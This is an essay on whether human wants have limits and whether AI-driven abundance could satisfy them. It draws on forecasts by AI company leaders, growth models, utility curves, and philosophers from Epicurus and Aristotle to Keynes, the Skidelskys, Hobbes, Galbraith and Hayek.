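# Whether human values are bounded, and whether abundance can satisfy them

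## What it would mean for abundance to satisfy human wants

In the debate about advanced artificial intelligence, abundance means that the goods and services an economy can produce are cheap enough for everyone to have far more than the rich have today. The question of whether people would then have what they want is much older than the technology. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether human wants have a limit, and economists about whether growth can ever satisfy them. A related dispute is whether a life, or a whole world, can become so good that nothing would improve it. These questions now have practical interest because the heads of leading AI companies are promising abundance.

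### The promise

Elon Musk, who runs the electric car maker Tesla, makes the boldest version of this claim. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of its January 2026 meeting in Davos, Musk says that economic output is the average productivity of a robot times the number of robots, and that he expects more robots than people. If AI also costs next to nothing, then in what he called the benign scenario nobody could "even think of something to ask the robot for". Quartz reported him as saying that the machines would "saturate all human needs". *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by September he was calling an age of abundance, with a "universal high income", the most likely outcome. At Tesla's shareholder meeting on December 3, he said that anyone might be able to have almost anything they want,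 according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026).

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects two inputs, intelligence and energy, to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With those and good governance, he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". He describes a loop in which people build the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way, those robots run the mines, trucks and factories that make more robots, and the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of electricity.

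In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests that economies might sustain growth of 10 to 20% a year, and he expects a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. He is the least optimistic of the three about what follows. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he argues that the hard part in such a world is "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits".

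All three men sell the technology, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. Economists have described a similar economy more neutrally. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, represents three stages of the economy with three equations for output, Y. Before industrialization, Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was fixed, so a growing population pushed earnings down to subsistence. Industry replaced land with capital, K, giving Y = A·F(K, L). People could build more factories but could not multiply workers in the same way, so labour became the scarce input, and output in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, together with capable robots, would give Y = A·F(K, L + M), where the machines M substitute perfectly for workers. People could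 then reproduce every input that matters in the equation, and no fixed input would limit output. This is partly because the equation has no term for land or anything else in fixed supply.

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) offers a more detailed model. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into bottlenecks, such as food, energy and science, without which growth stalls, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay fixed while everything else expands. Computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and output then grows at the same rate as computing power. Wages stay positive and are higher on average than in today's kind of economy, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers. The economy as a whole can therefore be abundant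 while most people have a claim on only a tiny share of it. Suppose, though, that governments solve that problem and everyone gets a generous share.

### Four questions

Would people then be satisfied? The word covers at least four different things:

- Can one person have everything he or she wants?
- Can everyone have that at the same time?
- Does well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person who lives it, have a ceiling?
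- Does the value of the world as a whole have a ceiling?

One old view holds that a person's wants have natural limits, so a finite amount of food, comfort and security is enough. Its opponents hold that wants grow with the means of meeting them. Musk's Davos remark fits the first view, at least on its face. Altman takes the second view and expects people to find "new things to want", with expectations rising about as fast as capabilities. He says that wonders soon become "table stakes". If he is right, the gap between what people have and what they want may never close, even though each generation would seem absurdly rich to the one before. Changing people's desires to fit the supply could close the gap, but philosophers dispute whether that would count as satisfying anyone.

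People's wants can conflict even if each person's wants are finite. Two runners may each want only to win the same race. Either could be satisfied, but not both, even if robots could make a million gold medals. Writers who stress positional goods, whose value to the owner depends on how they compare with what others have, conclude that some wants will remain unmet however much production increases.

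Getting what one wants may also differ from living well. Theories of well-being disagree about whether life could go any better for someone who wants only to watch television and has an endless supply of it. They also disagree about whether there is an upper limit to how good a life can be. Amodei raises a similar worry when he writes that people will need more than provision. He considers meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important", though he is optimistic that people can find them. When the investor Larry Fink asked Musk at Davos where human purpose would come from, Musk answered that nothing is perfect, and that a world cannot have both work that has to be done and amazing abundance for all.

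Even if the value of each life is bounded, the value of the world may not be, because it may depend on how many lives there are. If no life can score above 100, ten billion lives can total at most a trillion, but twenty billion can total up to two trillion, and the total is bounded only if the number of lives is. This assumes that value adds up across people. On the linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. On rival theories, the value of the whole future can level off, in some cases even if individual lives could improve forever.

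So a person could accept Musk's forecast about robots and still think, without contradiction, that rivalry would persist, that many contented people would have bad lives, and that a larger future would be better than a smaller one.

### Three curves

Much of the disagreement depends on what "limited" means, which comparing three utility functions can help clarify. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. In the three functions below, x is the quantity of resources a person has, in any convenient unit.

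| Units, x | u = x | u = ln x | u = x/(1+x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

On the straight line u = x, the millionth unit adds as much as the first. The other two curves show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. Diminishing returns don't imply an upper limit, though people often conclude that they do. The logarithm rises ever more slowly but eventually exceeds any given level. Multiplying x by ten always adds about 2.3, whether the person starts out poor or a billionaire.

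The third curve is bounded, meaning that it has a ceiling, here 1, that no quantity of resources can raise it above. But even this curve never goes flat, so the want it represents is not satiable in the strict sense. A want is satiable if a finite amount meets it in full, after which more adds nothing. The curve for such a want has to level off, for example by rising in a straight line with x up to ten units and staying flat from there on.

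At Amodei's upper figure of 20% growth a year, a quantity multiplies by about 6 in ten years and by about 9,100 in fifty. For someone who starts with one unit and shares fully in that growth, logarithmic utility rises by 0.18 every year for as long as the growth continues. On the bounded curve, the same person's utility goes from 0.5 to 0.86 in the first decade and to 0.9999 by the fiftieth year, after which centuries of further growth add almost nothing. Some writers see political hope in curves like this one because, if most people's values flatten early, a small share of a very large stock would nearly satisfy each of them and leave them little reason to fight over the rest.

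### A gamble

All three curves lead to the same choices between guaranteed amounts, because each ranks more above less. They can lead to different choices when the outcomes are uncertain. According to the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a person should multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total.

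Someone can have 1,000 units for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance of a prize and a 99% chance of 1 unit. How large must the prize be to make the gamble worth taking?

On the straight line, the gamble is better than the sure thing if 0.01 × P + 0.99 × 1 is more than 1,000, so the prize P must exceed 99,901. On the logarithmic curve, losing is worth ln 1 = 0, so 0.01 × ln P must exceed ln 1,000, which means P must exceed 1,000^100, or 10^300. On the bounded curve, no prize is large enough. The sure thing is worth 0.999, losing is worth 0.5, and any prize is worth less than 1, so the gamble is always worth less than 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Even for an unlimited prize, this person would need a better than 99.8% chance of winning to take the gamble.

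No one could deliver a prize of 10^300 units. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity might eventually grow from about 10^21 operations a second to 10^54, a factor of 10^33. If that factor is a fair guide to the largest possible prize, the person with the logarithmic curve turns down the 1% gamble too. At better odds, the two cautious people differ. With a prize of 10^33 units, the logarithmic person accepts once the chance of winning passes one in eleven, while the bounded person still requires 99.8%.

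Where the ceiling lies matters as much as whether there is one. The curve x/(1+x) reaches half its maximum at a single unit. If it is stretched to x/(1,000,000 + x), it reaches half its maximum at a million units, and a prize of about 111,000 units is enough to make the same 1% gamble attractive. This person's utility is still bounded, but 1,000 units is so far from the ceiling that the curve up to that point is almost a straight line. Some theorists argue, from the paradoxes that unbounded utility produces in more elaborate gambles, that any rational person's preferences must have a ceiling somewhere. But a proof that human values are bounded would not show whether abundance could bring anyone near the bound.

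### Local non-satiation

Local non-satiation, an assumption found in economics textbooks, seems to directly contradict Musk's forecast. It holds that, whatever bundle of goods a person has, there is another bundle they would prefer within any distance of it, however small.

Economists use this assumption to prove that competitive markets leave no way to benefit one person without harming another. The proof relies on people who choose well spending their whole budget, which follows from the assumption. If a shopper had money left over, there would be a preferred bundle similar enough for the leftover money to cover any extra cost, so the shopper could not have picked the best bundle they could afford.

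Local non-satiation requires only that, however close we look to any bundle of goods, there is another bundle the person prefers. The preferred bundle need not be bigger, so a person with all the bread she can eat satisfies the condition as long as she would like a little more music. The condition also doesn't imply that utility is unbounded. If a person's utility from x units is x/(1 + x), moving from x to x + h units adds h/((1 + x)(1 + x + h)), which is always more than zero. She therefore always prefers more, but at 1,000 units one more adds only about a millionth, and her total utility never reaches 1.

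Replacing any utility function u, bounded or not, with u/(1 + |u|) preserves its ranking of every pair of bundles and puts all its values between −1 and 1. Observing people's preferences among bundles that involve no risk, for however long, therefore cannot show that their utility is unbounded.

Local non-satiation does rule out a person who has reached a bundle of goods that no slightly different bundle would improve on. If Musk means that people will want nothing more of any kind, he and the textbooks cannot both be right. If he means only that people will run out of things to ask a robot for, both can be right, because people may still want things that robots cannot supply. Economists adopted the assumption to describe people who face prices and budgets, and it is not evidence about what people would still want once most prices had fallen close to zero.

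## The view that human wants have natural limits

Many ancient philosophers thought that a sensible person needs only a moderate amount of property, and that anyone who keeps wanting more has misunderstood what property is for. Several modern economists and philosophers have revived this idea, and some now apply it to AI.

### Desires and their limits

Epicurus, who taught in Athens from 306 BCE, recommended plain food. His *Letter to Menoeceus* divides desires into natural and groundless ones ("empty" in another translation), and divides natural desires into necessary and unnecessary ones. A desire is necessary if people have to satisfy it to stay alive, to rid the body of discomfort or to be happy. An ancient note gives examples: a thirsty man's desire for drink is natural and necessary, a desire for expensive food is natural but unnecessary, and a desire for crowns or for statues of oneself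 is groundless.

For Epicurus, only the empty desires lack a limit. *Principal Doctrines* holds that bodily pleasure stops increasing once the pain of want has gone, and after that can only vary. A hungry person who fills up on bread has reached the maximum. A banquet would have given him a different pleasure but not a greater one, so his want for food can be fully satisfied. A man's desire for statues has no such limit, because it comes from a belief about the value of honour, and he can always imagine more honour. A natural desire can lose its limit in the same way. Epicurus says that when someone pursues a thing intensely although going without it would cause no pain, a false opinion sustains the desire.

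Epicurus offers only limited support to anyone who promises that abundance will satisfy people. He thought that what nature requires was already easy to get. On his view, robots would add variety for people who were already content and would not help the ambitious. But he underestimated how hard basic needs were to meet in antiquity, when harvests failed and doctors could cure very little. He also held that severe pain is brief and that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain, which many people with chronic illnesses would dispute. Cheap, effective medicine could satisfy their natural wants when philosophy alone would not.

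The claim that freedom from pain is the greatest possible pleasure is also hard to believe. Someone who feels perfectly well and then hears a wonderful concert will usually think that the evening improved. Epicurus has to reply that the concert varied their pleasure without increasing it. If he is wrong, living simply may still be good advice, but bread and water are not enough for the greatest possible pleasure.

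### Wealth as a tool

Aristotle, writing about a generation earlier, found a limit without relying on that claim. Thakkar (2023), in *Aristotle on Moneymaking*, reconstructs the argument from Book I of the *Politics* and related texts. Living well means exercising the virtues over a whole life, and property is a tool for doing so. Once a person has as much of a tool as the task requires, more is useless or gets in the way. The property a household needs is therefore limited, and the limit depends on the life its members are trying to lead. The limit need not be low, since Thakkar notes that, for Aristotle, generosity may take a certain amount of property, and so may magnificence, the virtue of spending well on a grand scale.

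Aristotle thought the desire for wealth loses its natural limit when money becomes the goal. People can wear a shoe or trade it, but money measures only what things fetch in trade. One pile of coins differs from another only in size, so a person whose goal is the pile can never finish. His example is Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold. He accepted earning money to supply a household, but thought it was a mistake to treat money as an end in itself. He thought people make this mistake because they care about living rather than living well, or because they confuse living well with bodily pleasure and expect money to buy ever more of it.

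Historians disagree about what sets Aristotle's natural limit. S. Todd Lowry thought the limit holds as long as a person seeks money only to buy things to use, so a man who drives all forty of his cars is within it. DesRoches (2014), in *On Aristotle's Natural Limit*, replies that the limit depends on what a human being needs in order to flourish, whatever the owner plans to do with the cars. This reading fits Aristotle's text better, but it means nobody can find the limit without first settling what a good life is.

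DesRoches also argues that someone who pursues money endlessly cannot flourish, partly because the pursuit takes time he needs for friends and leisure. That reason would mostly not apply in an economy run by robots, since machines could make money for him while he spent time with friends. Two other reasons would still apply, that money is only a means and that craving ever more of it is a vice of excess. But these are unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already accept Aristotle's ethics.

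Aristotle applied this view to the free men who headed households, and the property he thought sufficient for them included slaves. In the same book he wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. So abundance matters more on his view than on Epicurus's, because it could give everyone the leisure that a few Athenians got from slave labour.

### The end of the economic problem

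The economist John Maynard Keynes based a forecast on the idea of limited wants in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), which he first gave as a talk in 1928 and published in October 1930, during a slump. He begins by estimating that the average standard of living in the civilized parts of the world at most doubled between about 2000 BCE and 1700 CE. Then, he says, capital began to accumulate, inventions multiplied, and living standards in Europe and the United States rose about fourfold. Capital that grows at 2% a year multiplies about sevenfold in a century, and he thought that technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He concluded that people in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times better off by 2030.

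Keynes then divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them would make them superior to their neighbours. He thought relative needs may well be insatiable, since they rise with the general level. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon, in the sense that they would rather put any extra effort into something other than getting richer. So, if there were no important wars and no important growth in population, the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly solved within a hundred years.

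His sense of "satisfied" is weaker than Epicurus's. More income could still do people some good, as long as they would rather have the time. But even this requires wants to taper off quite sharply, as the three curves in the previous section show. Suppose a woman lives on her wages, the value of her free time doesn't change, and her hourly wage rises eightfold:

- On the straight line, an extra hour's pay is worth eight times as much to her as before, so she has reason to work more.
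- On the logarithmic curve, the hour buys eight times as much but each unit is worth an eighth as much. The two effects cancel, and she works the same hours as before.
- On the bounded curve x/(1+x), if she consumed 2 units to begin with, an extra hour's pay is worth only about a quarter of what it was, so she works less.

Higher wages would therefore bring the leisure Keynes predicted only if a worker's utility flattens faster than a logarithm. Income she received whether or not she worked, such as Musk's "universal high income", would make her less inclined to work even if her utility were logarithmic.

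The rest of the essay is gloomier than its reputation. Keynes wrote that evolution had equipped people to struggle for subsistence, so solving the problem of subsistence would deprive them of their "traditional purpose", and he feared a general nervous breakdown. He saw early signs of it among well-off wives who no longer had to cook or clean and had found nothing more amusing to do. He regarded the idle rich as an advance party exploring leisure for everyone else, and thought most of them had failed disastrously. He suggested that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might put off the difficulty for a long time. He expected that people would eventually see the love of money for its own sake as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity", but he asked them to tolerate greed for another century because it was useful.

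Keynes mostly expected machines to take over farming, mining and manufacturing. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry that machines could take over more agreeable work too. They compared 417 occupations by how satisfying and meaningful workers find them and by how exposed they are to automation. With exposure estimates from 2013, the most exposed jobs tended to be less satisfying. With estimates from 2023, which account for language models, that relationship weakens or reverses, and the exposed jobs include teaching and therapy. Exposed jobs won't necessarily be replaced, and people could still teach for pleasure. But if machines take over such work, finding something worthwhile to do could be harder than Keynes feared.

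### What counts as enough

Robert Skidelsky, Keynes's biographer, wrote *How Much is Enough?* with his son Edward, a philosopher. In the Carnegie Council's transcript of a talk about the book, also titled *How Much is Enough?* (2012), Robert says that rich countries have roughly reached the standard of living Keynes forecast, but working hours have fallen far less than Keynes expected. Robert thinks Keynes went wrong by assuming that people have a fixed quantity of material wants. This is a little unfair, because Keynes did allow for insatiable relative needs but didn't expect them to keep people at work.

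The Skidelskys' answer is that "enough" means enough for a good life, which they say consists of seven basic goods.

| Basic good | What the Skidelskys mean by it |
|---|---|
| Health | A reasonable span of life with the body in good working order |
| Security | Good reason to expect life to go on much as before, without war or economic upheaval |
| Respect | Other people take one's views and interests seriously |
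| Personality | The ability to plan one's own life and carry out the plan |
| Harmony with nature | A sense of connection with the surrounding countryside |
| Friendship | Affection and trust, including within families |
| Leisure | Activity that people pursue for its own sake, as opposed to rest |

Robert and Edward Skidelsky deliberately leave happiness off their list of seven basic goods. Edward gives the example of a student who is serene about failing his exams because of a double dose of Prozac, and who might be better off worried. To bring the seven goods within reach, the Skidelskys propose shorter working hours, a basic income, a progressive tax on consumption and limits on advertising.

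Few of these goods are products. Robots could supply medicine and make incomes more secure, but they could not give a lonely man the respect of people he admires or befriend his neighbours for him. Abundance may therefore be unable to meet all of a person's needs, even if those needs are finite.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "enough" differently, in a claim about morality. In *On Inequality*, Frankfurt (2015) restates what he calls the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that what matters morally about money is that each person has enough. If everyone did, it would be of no special concern that some had more. He first argued for this in the article "Equality as a Moral Ideal", where he imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only forty units exist. If each person received four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each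 to eight people would save those eight.

Frankfurt uses "enough" to mean that a person has met a standard. He doesn't mean a limit beyond which more would be bad, as when someone has had enough to drink. A person has enough money if he is content with what he has, or if it would be reasonable for him to be. A reviewer of *On Inequality* writes that people need enough to lead lives they could reasonably regard as satisfying. That is well above bare survival. A contented person may still welcome a raise and know it would improve his life, but he doesn't feel that his life is lacking without it. Someone can also have enough money and still be miserable, if more money would not help.

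Frankfurt's doctrine is compatible with local non-satiation, and even with unbounded utility, because it limits only how much money matters to a satisfactory life, not how much people would like. Chung (2016), in *Is Harry Frankfurt’s “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?*, observes that the standard for having enough doesn't depend on what others have and may differ from person to person. It is therefore important that the standard is what a person could reasonably be content with. Otherwise, a billionaire who could not be content with less than a second billion would count as deprived.

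O'Neill and colleagues apply the idea to whole economies. They belong to the post-growth movement, which opposes the pursuit of economic growth in rich countries, and they want societies and AI systems to satisfice instead of optimising. They use "satisficing" to mean meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut". A society is inside the Doughnut when it is above the minimum for every need and below the ceiling for every environmental pressure. Because each minimum must be met separately, a surplus of electricity cannot make up for a shortage of health care, as it can in gross domestic product.

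One argument is that an AI instructed to get everyone into the Doughnut, the range between minimum living standards and ecological ceilings, would be less dangerous than one instructed to maximise GDP. That seems right, but the minimum standards alone would not limit the AI's use of resources, because it could always use more to make it less likely that anyone ever fell below them. The ceilings would have to provide the limit, and they cover only the harms that somebody thought to list.

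The two groups also disagree about why growth should stop. The environmental ceilings in the Doughnut might rise if clean energy became very cheap. Edward Skidelsky prefers not to rest a moral argument on a forecast about natural resources, because the forecast may be wrong. He thinks people who already have enough would be foolish to keep striving for more even if the planet could bear it.

### Mistaken wants

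Most of these writers describe the wants people ought to have. Keynes is the main exception, since he was predicting behaviour. Aristotle admits that money-makers pile up coins without limit. Robert Skidelsky calls insatiability universal and blames capitalism for releasing it from moral restraint. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what is enough and limit their desires accordingly, which would hardly be necessary if desires had their own limits. They warn that unlimited pleasure-seeking can destroy the ability to enjoy anything, but they rely on a psychiatrist's book about addiction, which is weak evidence about the effects of cheap houses and holidays.

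Examples of greedy people therefore don't refute the view. Its opponents may not believe that wants are literally unlimited, either. The psychologist Paul Bain submitted a paper questioning whether wants are insatiable to an economics journal, and the chief editor rejected it. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain quotes the editor as saying that very few economists seriously believe in "literal non-satiation".

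A critic can object that the argument is circular. If a philosopher calls every limitless want a mistake, then of course all proper wants have limits. Epicurus has a partial answer, because he ties empty desires to beliefs that can turn out to be false. Some people seek fame, he says, because they think it will make them safe. If it does, they have gained something naturally good, and if it doesn't, they have failed by their own standard. Someone who learned this and lost interest in fame would confirm his diagnosis. (Whether talking people out of their desires counts as satisfying them is another matter.)

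But this test does not identify every limitless want. A mathematician who has proved one theorem wants to prove another, and she need not believe anything false or care about beating her colleagues. Epicurus could call her desire natural but unnecessary if she would feel no pain without mathematics, but he would then have to admit that some natural desires have no limit.

Liberals object on political grounds. As Commonweal notes in discussing the Skidelskys, needs depend on a shared idea of the good life, and followers of the philosopher John Rawls don't want the state to promote one. The Skidelskys reply that people can be wrong about ethics and disagree about it less than sceptics suppose. They say people everywhere value health, friendship and respect, and count their absence as a misfortune. That is good evidence that these things belong on the Skidelskys' list of basic goods, but it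 doesn't show that the list is complete or that people agree on how much of each is enough.

### When the uses multiply

Aristotle says that the end limits the means, but in the same discussion he says that medicine seeks health without limit. This gap in his argument made little difference in his day, because a physician had few tools and could soon have all the useful ones. Each new treatment since then has given sick people a sensible use for more money. The gap matters for abundance because, if the end has no limit and inventors keep finding new means to it, the amount of useful property can keep growing too.

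The Skidelskys try to set a limit on health as a goal by defining it as living out a reasonable span. They complain that modern medicine adds poor-quality years at the end of life. If AI helped researchers add fifty good years, this complaint would no longer apply, and it would seem arbitrary to insist that eighty years was the reasonable span.

Security raises a different problem, because the want for it can be bounded and still impossible to satisfy fully. If each extra year's worth of savings halves a family's risk of ruin, ten years' savings leave a risk of about one in a thousand, and twenty leave about one in a million. The benefit has a ceiling, since the risk cannot fall below zero, but no finite sum reaches it. Epicurus would tell the family to settle for tolerable security and to look for it in friendship, which he thought did more for safety than anything else. That is sensible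 advice, though following it means accepting some risk that more savings would reduce.

Knowledge is the hardest case for this view. When an audience member objected that the Skidelskys had left out creativity, Edward Skidelsky replied that people naturally strive for beauty and knowledge and don't always need money as a motive. But they may still need money to do the work, since a particle collider costs billions even if none of its physicists are motivated by pay.

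Aristotle's most promising reply starts from a remark in his *Rhetoric*, which Thakkar cites, that wealth consists more in using things than in owning them. Use takes time, and a person is awake for about sixteen hours a day. A new pastime has to displace an old one, so there is some limit to what anyone can personally enjoy, although an hour in orbit uses far more resources than an hour's walk. The reply works less well for projects that run without their owner's attention, such as a hospital or a space telescope. Keynes thought it would remain reasonable to pursue wealth for other people after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself. If everyone already had enough, that reason would weaken too. The main uses left for a great fortune would be open-ended ones, such as research and longer life, and neither Aristotle nor the Skidelskys offer a convincing place to stop spending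 on these.

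## The view that human wants keep growing

People who think wants keep growing say that satisfying one want leads to another, though they disagree about why. Some think people need ever more to protect what they have, others blame boredom, and others point to inventions that create new wants. Abundance would weaken some of these causes and strengthen others.

### Security, luxury and boredom

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described happiness as continual movement from one desire to the next. He rejected the ancient idea of a final good that leaves a person content, and said that a man could no more live without desires than without senses. He thought everyone had a "restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death".

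His main reason is that people can't be sure of keeping what they have unless they get more. He says they don't always hope for greater pleasure, and many could be content with moderate power. Suppose two neighbouring farmers each want only a safe farm. One hires a guard, the other feels less safe and hires two, and the first then needs three. No number of guards satisfies both, even though each man's want is modest.

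Abundance could make people even less secure, since factories that multiply everyone's food could also multiply everyone's weapons. Hobbes's remedy was a government strong enough to protect people from each other, and he thought that the desire for ease or for knowledge inclines people to obey one. If that works, people can stop building up their defenses against each other. This part of his argument is therefore about how people behave when they are insecure, and they might behave differently in a secure world.

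Hobbes also says that kings who have made themselves safe go on to want something new. Some want fame from conquest, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and some want admiration for their skill in an art. He doesn't explain why this has to happen. A king who wants ease is much easier to satisfy than one who wants conquests, so a new desire isn't necessarily a bigger one.

Plato had described a different kind of escalation about two thousand years earlier. In Book II of the *Republic*, Socrates imagines a small city whose people live on bread, olives, cheese and figs. Glaucon, Plato's brother, calls it a city for pigs and asks for couches and proper dishes. Socrates considers the simple city the healthy one, but he agrees to describe a luxurious one. The luxurious city needs cooks, actors and hairdressers, and more doctors because of the richer diet. It also needs more land, so it goes to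 war with its neighbours and needs an army.

The citizens of Plato's luxurious city don't want doctors or soldiers for their own sake, so the city's needs grow faster than the number of things its citizens enjoy. Cheap robots could supply much of the extra labour. Plato gives a good reason to think that the simple city would not satisfy people like Glaucon, who already know luxuries such as couches, but he gives no reason to think that human wants keep growing without end.

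The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argues in *The World as Will and Representation* that every desire starts from a lack, and so from pain. Getting what we want ends the pain, but what we got soon loses its charm. Then we either want something new or become bored, which Schopenhauer thought was just as hard to bear. On this view abundance can itself cause suffering, because people who get everything too easily have nothing left to want and become bored.

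Schopenhauer's evidence includes the prisons of Philadelphia, where solitary confinement and idleness drove some prisoners to suicide. But the prisoners had lost their freedom, company and occupations, so their misery is evidence about people whose wants go unmet. The idle rich, who also worried Keynes, are a better example.

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) considers what people would do in a "solved world" where machines have made human labour obsolete. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he writes that a reader might run out of interesting things to find in Shakespeare after a few decades, but that the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. The desire for tea comes back without growing, as hunger does, so a fixed daily supply can satisfy it. Even if Schopenhauer is right that people never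 stop wanting things, it doesn't follow that they want more and more.

### Whether production creates the wants it meets

Economics textbooks often make a stronger claim than any of these philosophers. Bain quotes one, by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which attributes scarcity to "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources". But scarcity doesn't require unlimited wants. If people want a hundred loaves and there are ninety, bread is scarce. Bain complains that the textbooks offer either no evidence for unlimited wants or anecdotes, such as the car buyer who will obviously soon want a better car. (Surveys have since tested the claim more directly.)

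In *The Affluent Society*, first published in 1958, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1998) attacked the importance that economists attach to increasing output. If each additional good brings less satisfaction, producing more should matter less as a country grows richer. Galbraith says economists avoided this conclusion in two ways. They assumed that consumers keep adding new kinds of goods, so the latest purchase is as welcome as the first. They also refused to compare a person's satisfactions at different times. On this view, a man who once needed a sound roof and now wants cable television has changed, so nobody can say that the television matters less to him than the roof did.

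Galbraith thought this defied common sense, but he admitted he couldn't disprove it. He argued instead that production creates many of the wants it satisfies, which he called the dependence effect. This happens passively when households want what their neighbours buy, and actively through advertising. Americans spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, though he conceded that not all of it created wants.

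Galbraith imagines a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, or kitchenware, or orange squash. Finding him the shirts would make sense. But if he had raised the demons himself, and each shirt stirred them up further, he might do better with fewer demons than with more shirts. Galbraith concludes that a richer society may be no better off than a poorer one, because it has more wants as well as more goods. He agrees that wants keep growing, but denies that this makes it urgent to meet them.

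Friedrich Hayek, an economist who defended free markets, answered Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He accepts that people learn most of their wants from others, and suggests that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. But he denies that a want is unimportant because it is learned. Nobody wanted novels before there were novels, and schools work hard to give children a taste for them, so he argues that Galbraith's reasoning, if sound, would show that literature is worthless.

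Hayek also thinks Galbraith exaggerates the power of producers. Each producer tries to influence consumers, but so do its rivals, and consumers learn from each other as well. He also criticizes Keynes's division of needs into absolute and relative ones. He argues that most of what people value in civilized life is neither, because they learned to want it from others but don't want it in order to outrank them.

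Hayek is right that where a want comes from doesn't determine how much it matters. Galbraith's best counterargument is that a hungry man never needs an advertisement to know he wants food, so wants that need advertising can't be urgent. But someone with dangerously high blood pressure often feels nothing and has to be told about it, and treatment may save their life.

Literature is a convenient example for Hayek, though, because someone who learns to love Jane Austen is usually better off than if they had never heard of her. Cigarettes fit Galbraith's account better, since much of what a smoker gets from a cigarette is relief from a craving that earlier ones caused. The useful test is whether a person is better off with the want and its satisfaction than with neither. Galbraith and Hayek give no way to tell how much of modern consumption passes this test. Advertising budgets are a poor measure,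 because a campaign that moves drinkers from one cola to another may create no new want.

Neither Galbraith nor Hayek shows that wants have no limit. Galbraith argues that wants grow because production does, so they might stop growing if production and salesmanship did. Hayek argues only that people still have important unmet needs.

### Goods that did not exist before

New goods provide a better argument for growing wants. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. More horses make its people better off, but only up to a ceiling. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is probably above that ceiling, because no number of horses can replace modern medicine. He compares the American with a middle-class member of a Horde where everyone has a million times as many horses, so that social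 rank doesn't affect the comparison. He admits that he is relying on intuition.

In his model, the utility from each good has a ceiling, and total utility is the sum over all the goods. Suppose c units of a good give 1 − 1/c units of utility, for any c of at least 1, so that no good can give more than 1. Someone who spreads 100 units of consumption evenly over ten goods gets 10 × 0.9 = 9. With a million units spread evenly over the same ten goods, she gets just under 10. But if she spreads her original 100 units evenly over twenty goods, she gets 20 × 0.8 = 16.

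So inventing ten new goods does far more for her than any quantity of the old ones. Trammell concludes that economic growth could in principle raise each person's welfare without limit if it keeps producing goods that are different enough. A loaf twice the size doesn't count, because people could already buy two loaves.

This is another reason people might not take the leisure that Keynes predicted. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell says that standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to trade consumption for other things. If a woman's wage rises eightfold and the range of goods does too, she can have eight times as many goods without having more of any one of them. As with the straight-line utility function, an extra unit of consumption is worth as much to her as before, so the higher wage gives her more reason to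 work, even though the value she can get from any one good is limited.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) tried to measure how much better American lives have become, without assuming a fixed ceiling. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. At the US government's current figure of $13.7 million, a person would want about $1,370 to accept an added one-in-10,000 risk of death. Someone who asks a high price for that risk either finds life very good or has little use for another dollar. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to estimate how the usefulness of a dollar has changed, and attribute the rest of the change in that price to better lives. By their estimate, lifetime utility in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, compared with roughly a doubling in a conventional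 calculation from consumption alone.

This result is fragile. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. In one of Trammell and Jones's versions, it fell by about 0.5% a year between 1980 and 2024, the period that brought the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. This fall may be partly because they had to combine two data sources. Their measure also includes everything else that makes life worth keeping, such as freedom and a better climate, so even a reliable fivefold rise would not show how much new goods had contributed.

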